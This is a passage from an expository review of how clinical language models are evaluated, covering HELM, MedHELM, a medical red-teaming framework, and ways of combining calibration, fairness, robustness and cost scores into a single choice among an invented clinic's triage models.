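In *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing*, Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built a graph network to predict type 2 diabetes from patients' earlier notes. The network links the events in each note by their order in time and represents them with vectors from an encoder. The researchers compared it with several language models, including a fine-tuned Llama with 1 billion parameters, on data from a private hospital and from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital dataset.

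| Measure | Graph network | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, private hospital | 0.722 | 0.651 |
| AUROC, MIMIC-IV | 0.675 | 0.644 |
| Lowest AUROC for a racial group, MIMIC-IV | 0.500 | 0.564 |

The graph network had a higher average AUROC than Llama in both datasets, but for Asian patients in MIMIC-IV it was no better than chance. On that evidence, a hospital that cared most about its worst-served group would choose Llama despite its lower average. At the private hospital, the graph network also had the best result for the worst-served group, so both criteria favor it there.

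The evidence for the conflict is weak. The MIMIC-IV test had only 291 patients, and Asian patients were the smallest racial group. The graph network also used up to five notes per patient and an external medical knowledge base, while Llama used two notes. Llama's lower AUROC may be partly due to this missing information.

The graph network took 0.01 seconds per patient and 44 MB of memory, against 0.2 seconds and 2.4 GB for Llama. But the events first had to be extracted and linked, which took about 42 seconds per note at the private hospital and 16 seconds in MIMIC-IV. With this step included, the graph network was by far the slower option for a new patient. Chaturvedi and colleagues expect that running the step in parallel would make it much faster.

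The table below lists what the five medical studies measured besides accuracy or discrimination. No study covered all five properties, and only one compared patient groups. The toxicity column is empty partly because these tasks have fixed answers.

| Study | Calibration | Subgroup fairness | Toxicity | Robustness | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ravichandran and colleagues | | | | Later records, for transplant failure only | |
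| Deka | ECE and log-likelihood | | | New tasks, order of options | Time per request, encoders only |
| Dippel and colleagues | Brier score only | | | Two hospitals left out of training | Operations, time and memory |
| Li and Wicker | ECE and log-likelihood | | | Noise in the router's input, unfamiliar topics | Added computation and memory |
| Chaturvedi and colleagues | | Sex, race and ethnicity | | | Time and memory |

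## How existing frameworks set the measures side by side

The five studies in the last table used different tests and measures, so a buyer can't combine their results into one comparison. Evaluation frameworks are meant to solve this problem, each with a fixed set of tests and measures that researchers run on many models in the same way.

### HELM: seven kinds of metric on the same tests

The approach goes back to HELM, a general framework from Stanford. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) used it to test 30 models from 12 organisations. Before that, developers had mostly picked their own tests, and the original papers for Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model had no test datasets in common. On average, models had results for only 17.9% of HELM's core tests, which the team raised to 96%.

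HELM has 16 core scenarios, each defined by a task, a subject area and a language. With seven kinds of metric, that makes 112 cells, and the team filled 98 of them. Some gaps are probably unavoidable, such as toxicity scores for multiple-choice answers. These are the seven kinds of metric:

- **Accuracy:** the share of right answers, or a similar score for tasks such as summarisation.
- **Calibration:** expected calibration error, based on the probabilities that models gave their answers.
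- **Robustness:** worst-case accuracy when the input has changes such as typos.
- **Fairness:** worst-case accuracy when the input has changes such as a different dialect. Where the data recorded who wrote or appeared in a text, the team also compared groups.
- **Bias:** how often the generated text mentions different demographic groups, and how often it links them to stereotypes.
- **Toxicity:** the share of outputs that Perspective API scored as toxic.
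- **Efficiency:** mainly the time a model needs to respond.

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that properties such as fairness are contested and could be measured in many other ways. A hospital would probably want to know whether a model misses more emergencies in one group of patients, and changing the dialect measures this only indirectly.

Every model received the same prompts, with five solved examples. This matters because earlier researchers had seen one model's accuracy on one task range from 30% to 80% depending on the prompt. Bommasani, Liang and Lee report in *Language Models are Changing AI* that the best prompting method varied by model and task, and that changing it could alter the relationship between accuracy and calibration. Using the same prompts therefore makes a comparison consistent but may favour some models. It also excludes encoders with a classification head, such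 as the invented clinic's candidate A.

### What HELM found in 2022

The models are long out of date, but some of the findings explain why later researchers wanted several measures. Accuracy, robustness and fairness were strongly correlated across all the scenarios, and one model, text-davinci-002, did best on all three. One exception was TNLG v2, a model with 530 billion parameters. It was the third most accurate on NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, but its score fell from 72.6% to 38.9% when the team perturbed the text.

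The relationship between calibration and accuracy varied by benchmark. More accurate models were worse calibrated on HellaSwag, where models choose the most likely continuation of a passage, but better calibrated on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions.

The correlation between accuracy and robustness is partly a result of how HELM defines robustness. If the original text counts as one of the versions, then

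worst-case accuracy = accuracy × (1 − flip rate)

where an answer counts as flipped if at least one changed version makes it wrong. Take three invented models whose answers become less stable as their accuracy rises:

| Accuracy | Flip rate | Worst-case accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 47.5% |
| 70% | 10% | 63% |
| 90% | 15% | 76.5% |

The most accurate model gets the best robustness score even though it has the highest flip rate. HELM's fairness score has the same form, so it would behave the same way. The effect is strongest when accuracy varies widely, as it did among HELM's 30 models. On a shortlist of models with similar accuracy, worst-case accuracy depends mostly on the flip rate and is more informative.

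The definition probably doesn't explain the whole correlation. In the small medical study by Purkayastha and colleagues, the more accurate models also tended to change their answers less often, and that rate isn't calculated from accuracy. But HELM's correlation alone is weak evidence that a more accurate model will also be more stable or fair.

### MedHELM: 37 medical benchmarks

Bedi, Cui and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to medicine in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. They listed 121 tasks in five categories, from diagnosis to billing, and 29 clinicians reviewed a draft of the list. The team then assembled 37 benchmarks and ran nine models on them.

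Fourteen of the benchmarks are private, so models are less likely to have seen the questions in training. *Securing Clinical Trust* (Talby, 2025) lists such exposure, called contamination, among the known flaws of leaderboards. But outsiders can't check the results on private benchmarks.

In the task list, 15 of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark each. The list includes the invented clinic's task, identifying urgent patient messages, but none of the four benchmarks in the messaging subcategory tests it. Those four cover summarising a conversation, finding confidential information in a note or message, and telling whether someone other than the patient wrote a message.

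The table shows each model's win rate (the share of its comparisons with other models that it won), its average score, and the cost of running and judging it on the whole suite.

| Model | Win rate | Average score | Running cost | Judging cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 | $892 | $958 |
| o3-mini | 0.66 | 0.77 | $802 | $960 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.74 | $780 | $792 |
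| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 | $769 | $768 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.74 | $648 | $766 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.43 | 0.71 | $43 | $772 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.37 | 0.71 | $39 | $766 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.30 | 0.70 | $173 | $767 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.23 | 0.68 | $360 | $772 |

The win rates are much further apart than the average scores, since a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

The paper compares models by total cost, which ranges from $805 to $1,850. But much of that pays for other models to judge the answers, which a hospital wouldn't necessarily do in everyday use. DeepSeek R1 costs 2.3 times as much as GPT-4o mini in total, but 23 times as much without the judging. The paper also reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved results comparable to the reasoning models at 15% lower cost. Without the judging, Claude was 13% cheaper than DeepSeek R1 and only 3% cheaper than o3-mini.

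The running costs, based on May 2025 prices, are upper limits because the team assumed that every answer used the maximum number of tokens allowed.

Scores also aren't comparable between categories. Models scored 0.74 to 0.85 on writing clinical notes and 0.53 to 0.63 on administrative work, and the paper recommends caution about administrative uses. But a panel of models graded the notes on a rating scale, while most administrative tasks required an exact match, so some of the gap may reflect more lenient scoring of the notes.

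The paper argues that general rankings don't predict medical ones. Its main example is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fell from the 86th percentile on a general leaderboard to the 44th on MedHELM. However, the general leaderboard had 224 models, while MedHELM had nine, most of them strong. Among the six models that the paper compares on both, Gemini dropped only from fourth to sixth, and o3-mini moved more, rising from fifth to second.

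Of the five properties, MedHELM covers only inference cost directly. Bedi, Cui and colleagues consider calibration crucial for clinical use but don't systematically assess it. They test the robustness of the scoring method, but not of the models' answers to reworded cases. In one benchmark, RaceBias, models judge whether each of 167 answers to medical questions contains harmful or race-based content. A model could do this well and still treat patients differently by race.

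### How far to trust the jury

Thirteen of the benchmarks require free-text answers, which the team scored with a jury of three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B). Each model rated every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity (or structure, in one benchmark), and the final score was the mean of the nine ratings.

To check the jury, 20 clinicians rated 56 of the answers, with at least two clinicians rating each. The table shows intraclass correlation coefficients, which measure agreement and equal 1 when it is perfect. The last two columns show how well ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with the clinicians. Both automatically measure an answer's similarity to a reference text, ROUGE-L by comparing words and BERTScore by comparing vectors from an encoder.

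| Answers | Jury and clinicians | Pairs of clinicians | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 31 visit notes | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 25 replies to patients' questions | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

The paper concludes that the jury agreed with clinicians more than clinicians agreed with one another, but the evidence for this is weak. The jury's agreement score of 0.47 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.10 to 0.69. The comparison also favours the jury, because the team compared the jury's ratings with the clinicians' average but compared the clinicians with one another in pairs. Averages contain less random error than single ratings, so agreement with them tends to be higher.

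On visit notes, the jury agreed with clinicians less than clinicians agreed with one another, and less than ROUGE-L did. The coefficient can also overstate this agreement, because it measures the reliability of the two ratings combined. A value of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.3 between the jury and the clinicians. A hospital choosing a model to write notes should have its own clinicians grade a sample.

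All three judges were also among the nine models under test, so they may have favoured their own answers. The team tried seven combinations of judges, and the rankings had an average correlation of almost 0.9. This check probably involved no outside judge, because there are seven ways to choose one, two or three judges from these three. The paper describes the combinations as having three judges each, but no number of models yields exactly seven groups of three.

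### The leaderboard since then

The public leaderboard has added newer models. According to a forecasting question from Good Judgment (2026), GPT-5 was first on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697. Both models date from 2025, so a buyer considering a later model will probably have to test it.

Some benchmarks have also become so easy that they no longer separate the best models. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM MedQA* reports results for 13 models from version 4.0.0 of MedHELM and marks the exam questions as saturated. Stanford AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* does the same for the race-bias test.

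Stanford put the original HELM software into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*. MedHELM is now a separate package and had a new release in September 2026. Its code is in a repository owned by Pacific AI, which tests and audits AI systems. CHAI's *Pacific AI* describes the company as the first to build MedHELM into its product.

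A hospital can add its own benchmark to MedHELM by supplying a prompt, a table of cases with correct answers and a short configuration file. Stanford CRFM's *MedHELM* guide lists exact match, text similarity and jury scores as the metrics for such benchmarks. The invented clinic could use the software to run B and C on its 1,000 messages and measure their accuracy, but it would have to calculate calibration, miss rates and flip rates itself.

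### A red-teaming framework with near-perfect scores

*A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (Feier, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) covers more safety topics than MedHELM. Everyone who wrote it works at John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models. One of them, Talby, gave his 2025 talk under Pacific AI's name, so the two medical frameworks are now commercially linked.

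Three clinicians wrote 1,500 scenarios in nine domains: clinical accuracy, safety, medical errors, bias, privacy, ethics, robustness, toxicity and integration with a clinic's systems. The team randomly selected 690 and gave them to 11 models. Some scenarios included deliberate complications, such as missing context or conflicting details. GPT-5 graded the replies on seven dimensions, and people reviewed 760 replies, about 10%, including all the high-risk ones. The table shows six of the models.

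| Model | Mean score | Median | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-BAI | 0.984 | 1.000 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5 | 0.979 | 1.000 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.973 | 1.000 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.948 | 0.958 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.887 | 0.917 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.791 | 0.849 | 0.00 |

Seven of the 11 models had a median score of 1, so at least half of their replies got full marks. With scores this close to the maximum, the test can't reliably rank the best models. The 0.005 gap between X-BAI and GPT-5 could be due to chance, and GPT-5 was also grading its own replies. The paper doesn't identify the maker of X-BAI. Oddly, GPT-3.5 Turbo, by far the oldest model, easily beat Gemini 2.5 Pro. A technical problem, such as replies that were cut short, might explain this better than a real difference in safety.

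These scores look very different from the median failure rate of 94% that Pan and colleagues found by red-teaming. Their automated agents kept changing each question to make the model fail, whereas Feier and colleagues used fixed scenarios. Both methods are called red-teaming, so before comparing results, a buyer should find out how hard the testers tried to make a model fail.

Feier and colleagues argue that a model's lowest score and the spread of its scores are better guides to clinical risk than its mean. This is a reasonable point, since one missed emergency can matter more than many good replies. Claude averaged 0.973 despite at least one complete failure. But the lowest score depends on a single reply and, like worst-case accuracy, cannot rise as testers add cases. The share of replies that clinicians judge dangerous would be a more stable measure. It would also need more human review,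 because the reviewers found that GPT-5 tended to give too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step.

The fairness results are hard to interpret. The paper reports that changing demographic details increased errors by 10% to 20%, without explaining whether this is a relative increase. If it is, an error rate of 5% would rise to between 5.5% and 6%. The paper also gives no separate scores for the scenarios with and without deliberate complications, so readers can't calculate a flip rate.

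### Same cases or separate test sets

The table compares how the three frameworks handle the five properties.

| Property | HELM | MedHELM | Nine-domain framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Same cases | Not measured | Not measured |
| Subgroup fairness | Same cases, with changes such as dialect | Separate test of recognising biased answers | Separate scenarios |
| Toxicity | Same cases, plus separate tests | Not reported | Separate scenarios |
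| Robustness | Same cases, with changes such as typos | Not reported | Separate scenarios, plus complications in others |
| Inference cost | Same cases | Upper limit for the whole suite | Not measured |

HELM is the only existing framework that covers calibration, fairness, toxicity, robustness and cost, but it isn't a medical framework. CLINIC, which tests models in 15 languages, uses separate questions for each property.

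Bommasani and colleagues argue for measuring every property in the setting where people will use the model, so that trade-offs are visible. With separate test sets, a lower score for fairness than for safety may only mean that the fairness questions were harder. Evaluators can still compare models on each set, but a model that is well calibrated on exam questions may not be well calibrated on patients' messages.

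Measuring confidence and errors on the same cases also shows whether problems occur together, which separate test sets can't. The invented clinic's model C is overconfident, and it missed 11 of the 20 urgent messages from non-native speakers. If C was at its lower confidence level on most of those 11, rather than 99% confident, the clinic could catch them by referring lower-confidence messages to a nurse.

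Some properties still need extra test cases, because abusive replies and urgent messages from small patient groups are both rare. HELM adds 26 scenarios for specific skills and risks, including toxicity. A clinic could likewise measure accuracy, calibration, robustness and cost on one set of its own messages, then add more messages from small patient groups and a separate set of prompts likely to provoke abusive replies. It should report the added cases separately, because including them in the main results would change the share of urgent messages and the mix of patients.

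## Turning several scores into one choice

A framework can report several scores for each model, but a clinic usually has to pick one model. The table collects the invented clinic's results. Error cost counts a missed urgent message as ten false alarms, and the subgroup gap is the difference in miss rate between non-native speakers and other patients. Toxicity is absent because A outputs only labels and B only single words. The numbers in brackets rescale each measure so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1:

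scaled score = (score − worst) / (best − worst)

| Measure | A (fine-tuned encoder) | B (prompted decoder) | C (reasoning decoder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error cost per 1,000 messages | 260 (1.00) | 475 (0.00) | 375 (0.47) |
| ECE | 0.010 (1.00) | 0.037 (0.13) | 0.041 (0.00) |
| Subgroup gap | 6 points (1.00) | 6 points (1.00) | 25 points (0.00) |
| Accuracy at the second hospital | 84% (0.00) | 91% (0.88) | 92% (1.00) |
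| Inference price per 1,000 messages | $0.10 (1.00) | $2 (0.89) | $17 (0.00) |

Five common rules for turning such a table into a choice give different answers here.

### The Pareto frontier

One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The buyer drops every dominated candidate, and those that remain form the Pareto frontier. To apply this rule, the buyer only has to know whether higher or lower scores are better on each measure.

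Ruling out dominated candidates also settles very little, because none of the three is dominated and the clinic still has to choose among them. C is the most accurate at the second hospital, and A is the best or joint best on everything else. B is more accurate than A at the second hospital and cheaper than C.

Each added measure gives a weak candidate another way to stay on the frontier. C dominates B on missed messages and false alarms, and B stays on the frontier only because of its price, its subgroup gap and a lead of 0.004 in ECE that could be due to chance. The rule works better with few measures. In the KlinikeBench figures, for example, GPT-6 Astra costs more per task than Claude Opus 5.5 and succeeds less often, so a buyer who cared only about cost and success rate could drop GPT-6 Astra.

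### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each scaled score by a weight and adds up the results. An ordinary average is a weighted sum with equal weights. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic* (2025) compares models by their mean score on seven tests. Using a weighted sum means accepting that a good score on one measure can make up for a bad score on another, at a rate fixed by the weights.

| Weight on second-hospital accuracy | Weight on each other measure | A | B | C |
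|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | **0.80** | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | **0.73** | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.80 | **0.82** |

If the other four measures share the remaining weight equally, A wins when the weight on second-hospital accuracy is below about 0.36, B wins between about 0.36 and 0.76, and C wins above about 0.76. Someone who sees the scores before setting the weights can therefore make any of the three win.

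Equal weights imply exchange rates that few people would defend. Suppose each false alarm costs $1, so that error cost and price are both in dollars. The candidates' error costs span $215 and their prices span $16.90, but both ranges are scaled to run from 0 to 1. Saving $1 on inference then counts as much as avoiding about $12.70 of errors.

The scaling also depends on which models are compared. With a weight of 0.6 on second-hospital accuracy, B beats C by 0.73 to 0.65. Removing A raises the lowest accuracy at that hospital from 84% to 91%. C's one-point lead over B then spans the whole scale, and C beats B by 0.70 to 0.30, although neither model has changed.

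A fixed scale avoids this problem, but the choice of scale still matters. If the clinic scored second-hospital accuracy from 0 at 50% to 1 at 100% and changed nothing else, the same weights would give A 0.81, B 0.69 and C 0.55. A weight of 0.6 has no clear meaning until the clinic has decided which results score 0 and 1. Zhang and Hardt (2024) similarly warn in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* that a single test can dominate an average if its scores are on a different scale.

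Weighted sums can also rule out a balanced candidate. Suppose three models score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45) on two measures. None dominates another, but the balanced model can't win with any weights. If the weights sum to 1, it always gets 0.45, and one of the other two gets at least 0.5.

### Counting the same thing twice

Suppose the clinic adds two more measures, overall accuracy and the relative drop in accuracy at the second hospital. Neither adds much information, since the drop is calculated from two accuracies and the error cost already reflects the clinic's own errors. With equal weights on all seven measures, B now scores highest at 0.63, ahead of A at 0.57 and C at 0.50, because the clinic has in effect given accuracy more weight without deciding to.

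Published benchmarks contain the same kind of overlap. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied six metrics that HELM reports for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Four are versions of exact match that differ only in how much extra text or formatting variation they allow. If all six metrics counted equally, accuracy would get two-thirds of the weight.

*Position* (2026) points out that averaging over more tests steadies a ranking only if the tests provide independent evidence, and that tests in one benchmark often share data sources and design choices. To guard against double counting, a clinic can identify the harm each measure represents and keep one measure per harm.

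### Mean win rate and a ranking that reverses

Mean win rate avoids the problem of scale by ignoring the size of each difference. It is the share of tests a model wins against each opponent, averaged over all opponents. If a tie counts as half a win, A gets 0.75, B 0.45 and C 0.30.

In a win rate, a lead of 0.004 in ECE counts as much as a 19-point difference in the subgroup gap. Win rates and average scores can also rank models differently. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet is ahead of GPT-4o by win rate but behind it by average score.

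A less obvious weakness of ranking models by their share of head-to-head wins is that a third model can change the order of two others. If X beats Y on three of five tests, X leads by 0.6 to 0.4. The vendor of Y could then enter a third model, Z, that is worse than both on those three tests and falls between them on the other two. Y would then lead X by 0.7 to 0.6.

| Place | Tests 1 to 3 | Tests 4 and 5 |
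|---|---|---|
| First | X | Y |
| Second | Y | Z |
| Third | Z | X |

- X beats Y on 3 of 5 tests and Z on 3 of 5, so its mean win rate is (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.6.
- Y beats X on 2 of 5 tests and Z on all 5, so its mean win rate is (0.4 + 1.0) / 2 = 0.7.
- Z beats X on 2 of 5 tests and Y on none, so its mean win rate is (0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.2.

Y now leads, although X still beats it on three of the five tests. Z loses to Y on every test, as a smaller version of Y might, so a vendor that releases several sizes of one model could gain this advantage without intending to.

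Such reversals are common in real data. Gordienko and colleagues ranked models on each of the 57 subjects in MMLU by accuracy, response time and output length, using average ranks, which give the same order as mean win rate. In 44 subjects, adding one model could swap the order of two others. In world history, for example, they added a version of Llama 2 that was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Claude 3 Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, because the Llama model was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5.

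### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every rule of this general kind has some such flaw. He was writing about elections, but the proof also covers benchmarks if the measures are the voters and the models are the candidates. It concerns rules that use only the order in which each measure ranks the models, and sets five conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
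- **Social ordering:** the result is a complete ranking that doesn't contradict itself.
- **Weak Pareto:** if every measure ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the order of X and Y depends only on how each measure ranks those two.
- **Non-dictatorship:** no single measure always decides the order.

With at least three models and two measures, no rule can meet all five conditions. Mean win rate violates independence, as the example with Z shows. Ranking by headline accuracy violates non-dictatorship, because accuracy alone determines the order.

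Majority voting, which puts X above Y if more measures favour X, satisfies independence but can go round in a circle. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from MMLU's questions on formal logic:

| Place | Accuracy | Response time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) |
| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) |
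| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Cycles like this occurred in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Despite the theorem, some comparisons do give a consistent ranking. Majority voting can't produce circles if the number of measures is odd and the models fit on a line, for example from smallest to largest, so that each measure has one best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. Across many small sets of models, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 81% of cases with one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics, and in every case with three accuracy metrics. In 18 benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tests differed in how they ordered the models, the more the overall ranking shifted after irrelevant changes. A clinic that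 compares calibration, fairness and cost wants measures that can rank models differently, so its rankings will probably be less stable than those from a benchmark made up of similar tests.

Gordienko and colleagues suggest reporting the ranking from majority voting if it is consistent. If it isn't, they suggest looking for one model that beats every other. If there is none, they suggest finding the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it, then choosing from that group by whatever matters most for the application.

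In the clinic's case, A beats B on three measures and loses on one, A beats C on four and loses on one, and B beats C on three and loses on two. This ranks A first, B second and C third, with no cycle, and adding a fourth candidate couldn't change the order of these three. But counting wins is as open to double counting as weighting the measures is. If headline accuracy and the relative drop are also included, A only ties with B, and C moves ahead of B.

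### Minimum requirements, then a ranking

Some failures, such as missing half of the emergencies, shouldn't be offset by a low price or other strengths. A clinic can therefore set minimum requirements and rank only the models that meet them. This assumes that the clinic knows where to set each minimum, and that a model just below one is unacceptable however good it is otherwise.

Suppose the clinic requires a model to miss at most 25% of urgent messages and reach 85% accuracy at the second hospital. None of the three models meets both requirements. A misses 20% of urgent messages but reaches only 84% accuracy at the second hospital. B and C meet the accuracy requirement but miss 45% and 35% of urgent messages.

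Rejecting all three models is a legitimate result, and a weighted sum can't produce it, because some candidate always has the highest total. The clinic can keep its current process, look for other models, or try to improve one of these three, for example by fine-tuning A on messages from the second hospital. It could also relax the limit to 84%, since a one-point difference may be due to chance. But if it changes a limit after seeing the results, the limit no longer protects anyone, so it should write down its requirements and the reasons for them before the test.

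Van Calster and colleagues object to the popular requirement of a minimum sensitivity, such as 90%, because it ignores how many false alarms it takes to reach that sensitivity, and they see no basis for it in decision theory. A rule that flags every message would miss none and so meet the clinic's 25% limit. Limits on missed messages therefore make sense only together with a limit on false alarms or a final ranking by cost. Whether a model meets such a limit also depends as much on the threshold as on the model, so C might qualify if the clinic flagged messages at a lower probability.

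### Expected cost and net benefit

Expected clinical cost is the total cost, in dollars, of a model's missed urgent messages, false alarms and inference. With the clinic's earlier figures, the totals are about $260 for A, $477 for B and $392 for C. This rule also needs weights, but they describe facts that a clinic can discuss and check, such as how much harm a day's delay does. Adding or removing a candidate doesn't change the other totals. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply, because the rule uses amounts and not just rankings.

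The clinic no longer needs to give second-hospital accuracy its own weight, because it can estimate what the models' errors there would cost. If C's 20 extra errors at the second hospital were all false alarms, its total cost would rise to $412. A's total would stay below $412 only if at most 7 of its 80 extra errors were missed urgent messages. If half of them were, A's total would be about $700. The kind of errors A makes there therefore matters far more than whether its accuracy is 84% or 85%.

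Medical researchers often use a closely related measure called net benefit. It is the share of patients whom a model rightly flags, minus the share it wrongly flags multiplied by a penalty:

NB(t) = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and incorrect flags, n is the number of patients, and t is the decision threshold. At the clinic's threshold of 1/11, or about 9%, the penalty is 0.1.

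| Sorter | Right flags per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Net benefit | Error cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 0.0740 | 260 |
| B | 55 | 25 | 0.0525 | 475 |
| C | 65 | 25 | 0.0625 | 375 |
| Flag everything | 100 | 900 | 0.0100 | 900 |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |

Error cost and net benefit rank these rows identically, because error cost here is 10,000 × (0.1 − net benefit). A's net benefit is 0.0115 higher than C's, which is equivalent to catching 11.5 more urgent messages per 1,000 with no extra false alarms.

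A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one. *Decision curve analysis* (Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, 2023) describes a comparison of two models that predict prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One had the better AUROC, 0.67 against 0.61, but was somewhat miscalibrated, so AUROC and calibration didn't settle which to use. The decision curve showed that neither model was better than a biopsy for every man unless the threshold was above 30%, and few men would want to wait for a risk that high. A hospital that only compared the two models with each other would have missed this.

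### How calibration enters through the threshold

In a decision curve, the threshold t sets the penalty for a false alarm and determines which patients the model flags, namely those with a predicted risk of at least t. If the predicted risks are wrong, the model flags the wrong patients given that penalty.

*Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats flagging nobody if the share of flagged patients who have the condition is above the threshold t, and beats flagging everybody if the share of unflagged patients who have it is below t. For A, 57% of flagged messages and 2.3% of the others are urgent, so it passes both tests at the 9% threshold, as do B and C. A model that overestimates risk can fail the first test, mostly at high thresholds, and one that underestimates risk can fail the second, mostly at low thresholds. Missing an emergency is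 usually much worse than a false alarm, so triage thresholds are low and underestimation is the greater danger.

The clinic's error costs so far are based on the models' labels, which amounts to flagging messages at a 50% chance of being urgent. To flag at 9%, the clinic has to use the models' probabilities. Suppose C labelled 60 messages "routine" with 90% confidence, and 12 of them were urgent. C gave each of these messages a 10% chance of being urgent, when the true rate was 20%. Because 10% is just above the 9% threshold, the clinic would now flag all 60. It would catch 12 more urgent messages and get 48 more false alarms, and C's error cost would fall from 375 to 303.

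If C had been 92% confident in those 60 answers, it would have given each an 8% chance of being urgent, just below the threshold, and the clinic would have lost the whole improvement. ECE would have risen by only about 0.001. C's answers at 99% confidence, of which 96% are right, account for about two-thirds of its ECE, but lowering their confidence to 96% wouldn't change any decisions at this threshold. *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models* likewise notes that net benefit is especially sensitive to miscalibration close to the threshold.

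ECE is therefore a poor choice for a weighted sum that includes error cost, because part of it has no effect on patients and the rest is already in the error cost if the clinic uses the probabilities. At the lower threshold, C would also miss only 23% of urgent messages, which meets the clinic's limit. It would have more false alarms at the second hospital too, so the clinic would need to check that its accuracy there stays above 85%. A gave its lower-confidence "routine" messages a 25% chance of being urgent, so the clinic should recalculate A's costs the same way before comparing the models.

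Expected cost and net benefit can give different results when a model is miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues explain that researchers who use expected cost normally search for the threshold that minimises it, which compensates for probabilities that are too high or too low. Their ovarian cancer model, ADNEX, underestimated risk, so the threshold with the lowest expected cost was 6%, although the assumed harms implied 10%. Net benefit keeps the threshold at 10% and so penalises the underestimate. A hospital that will tune the threshold on its own data can use the lowest expected cost, but one that will act on the stated probabilities should use net benefit.

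A hospital should also recalibrate models before comparing them. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues point out in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that a miscalibrated model can beat both default rules and still fall well short of what it could achieve. Accuracy is a poor measure of whether recalibration has worked. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, its Brier score and log-likelihood improved, but its accuracy at the 10% threshold fell markedly. Recalibration raised the predicted risks, so more women were above the threshold and there were more false alarms, each of which lowers accuracy as much as a missed cancer does.

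### Who should set the weights

Clinicians disagree about these harms. For ADNEX, discussions with doctors from several countries produced thresholds from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a doctor would accept 19 unnecessary major operations for each necessary one, and at 40% only 1.5. Van Calster and colleagues add that the right balance can vary with the patient's preferences and the health system. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary unless the threshold reflects real harms and benefits.

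A clinic may not have to settle the disagreement. It can collect a range of answers and check whether the choice changes. If a false alarm costs $1 and inference costs are included, model A has the lowest total cost on the clinic's own messages whenever a missed urgent message costs more than about $1.33. Staff who estimate that cost at $1.50 and staff who estimate it at $19 would therefore both choose A. If the choice did change within the range, the clinic would know which disagreement to resolve.

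The people who bear the consequences should have the main say in setting the weights: clinicians who know what a delay can do, nurses who handle the false alarms, and patients, including those from groups the models serve badly. Finance staff can supply prices, but putting a dollar value on a missed emergency isn't an accounting question. The vendor and whoever runs the test should have no vote on the weights, because the weights can easily decide which model wins.

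### When one number hides harm to a group

A total can improve while one group does worse. Moving from B to C lowers the clinic's error cost by 100, although C misses one more urgent message from non-native speakers. Judged by expected cost alone, C is clearly better.

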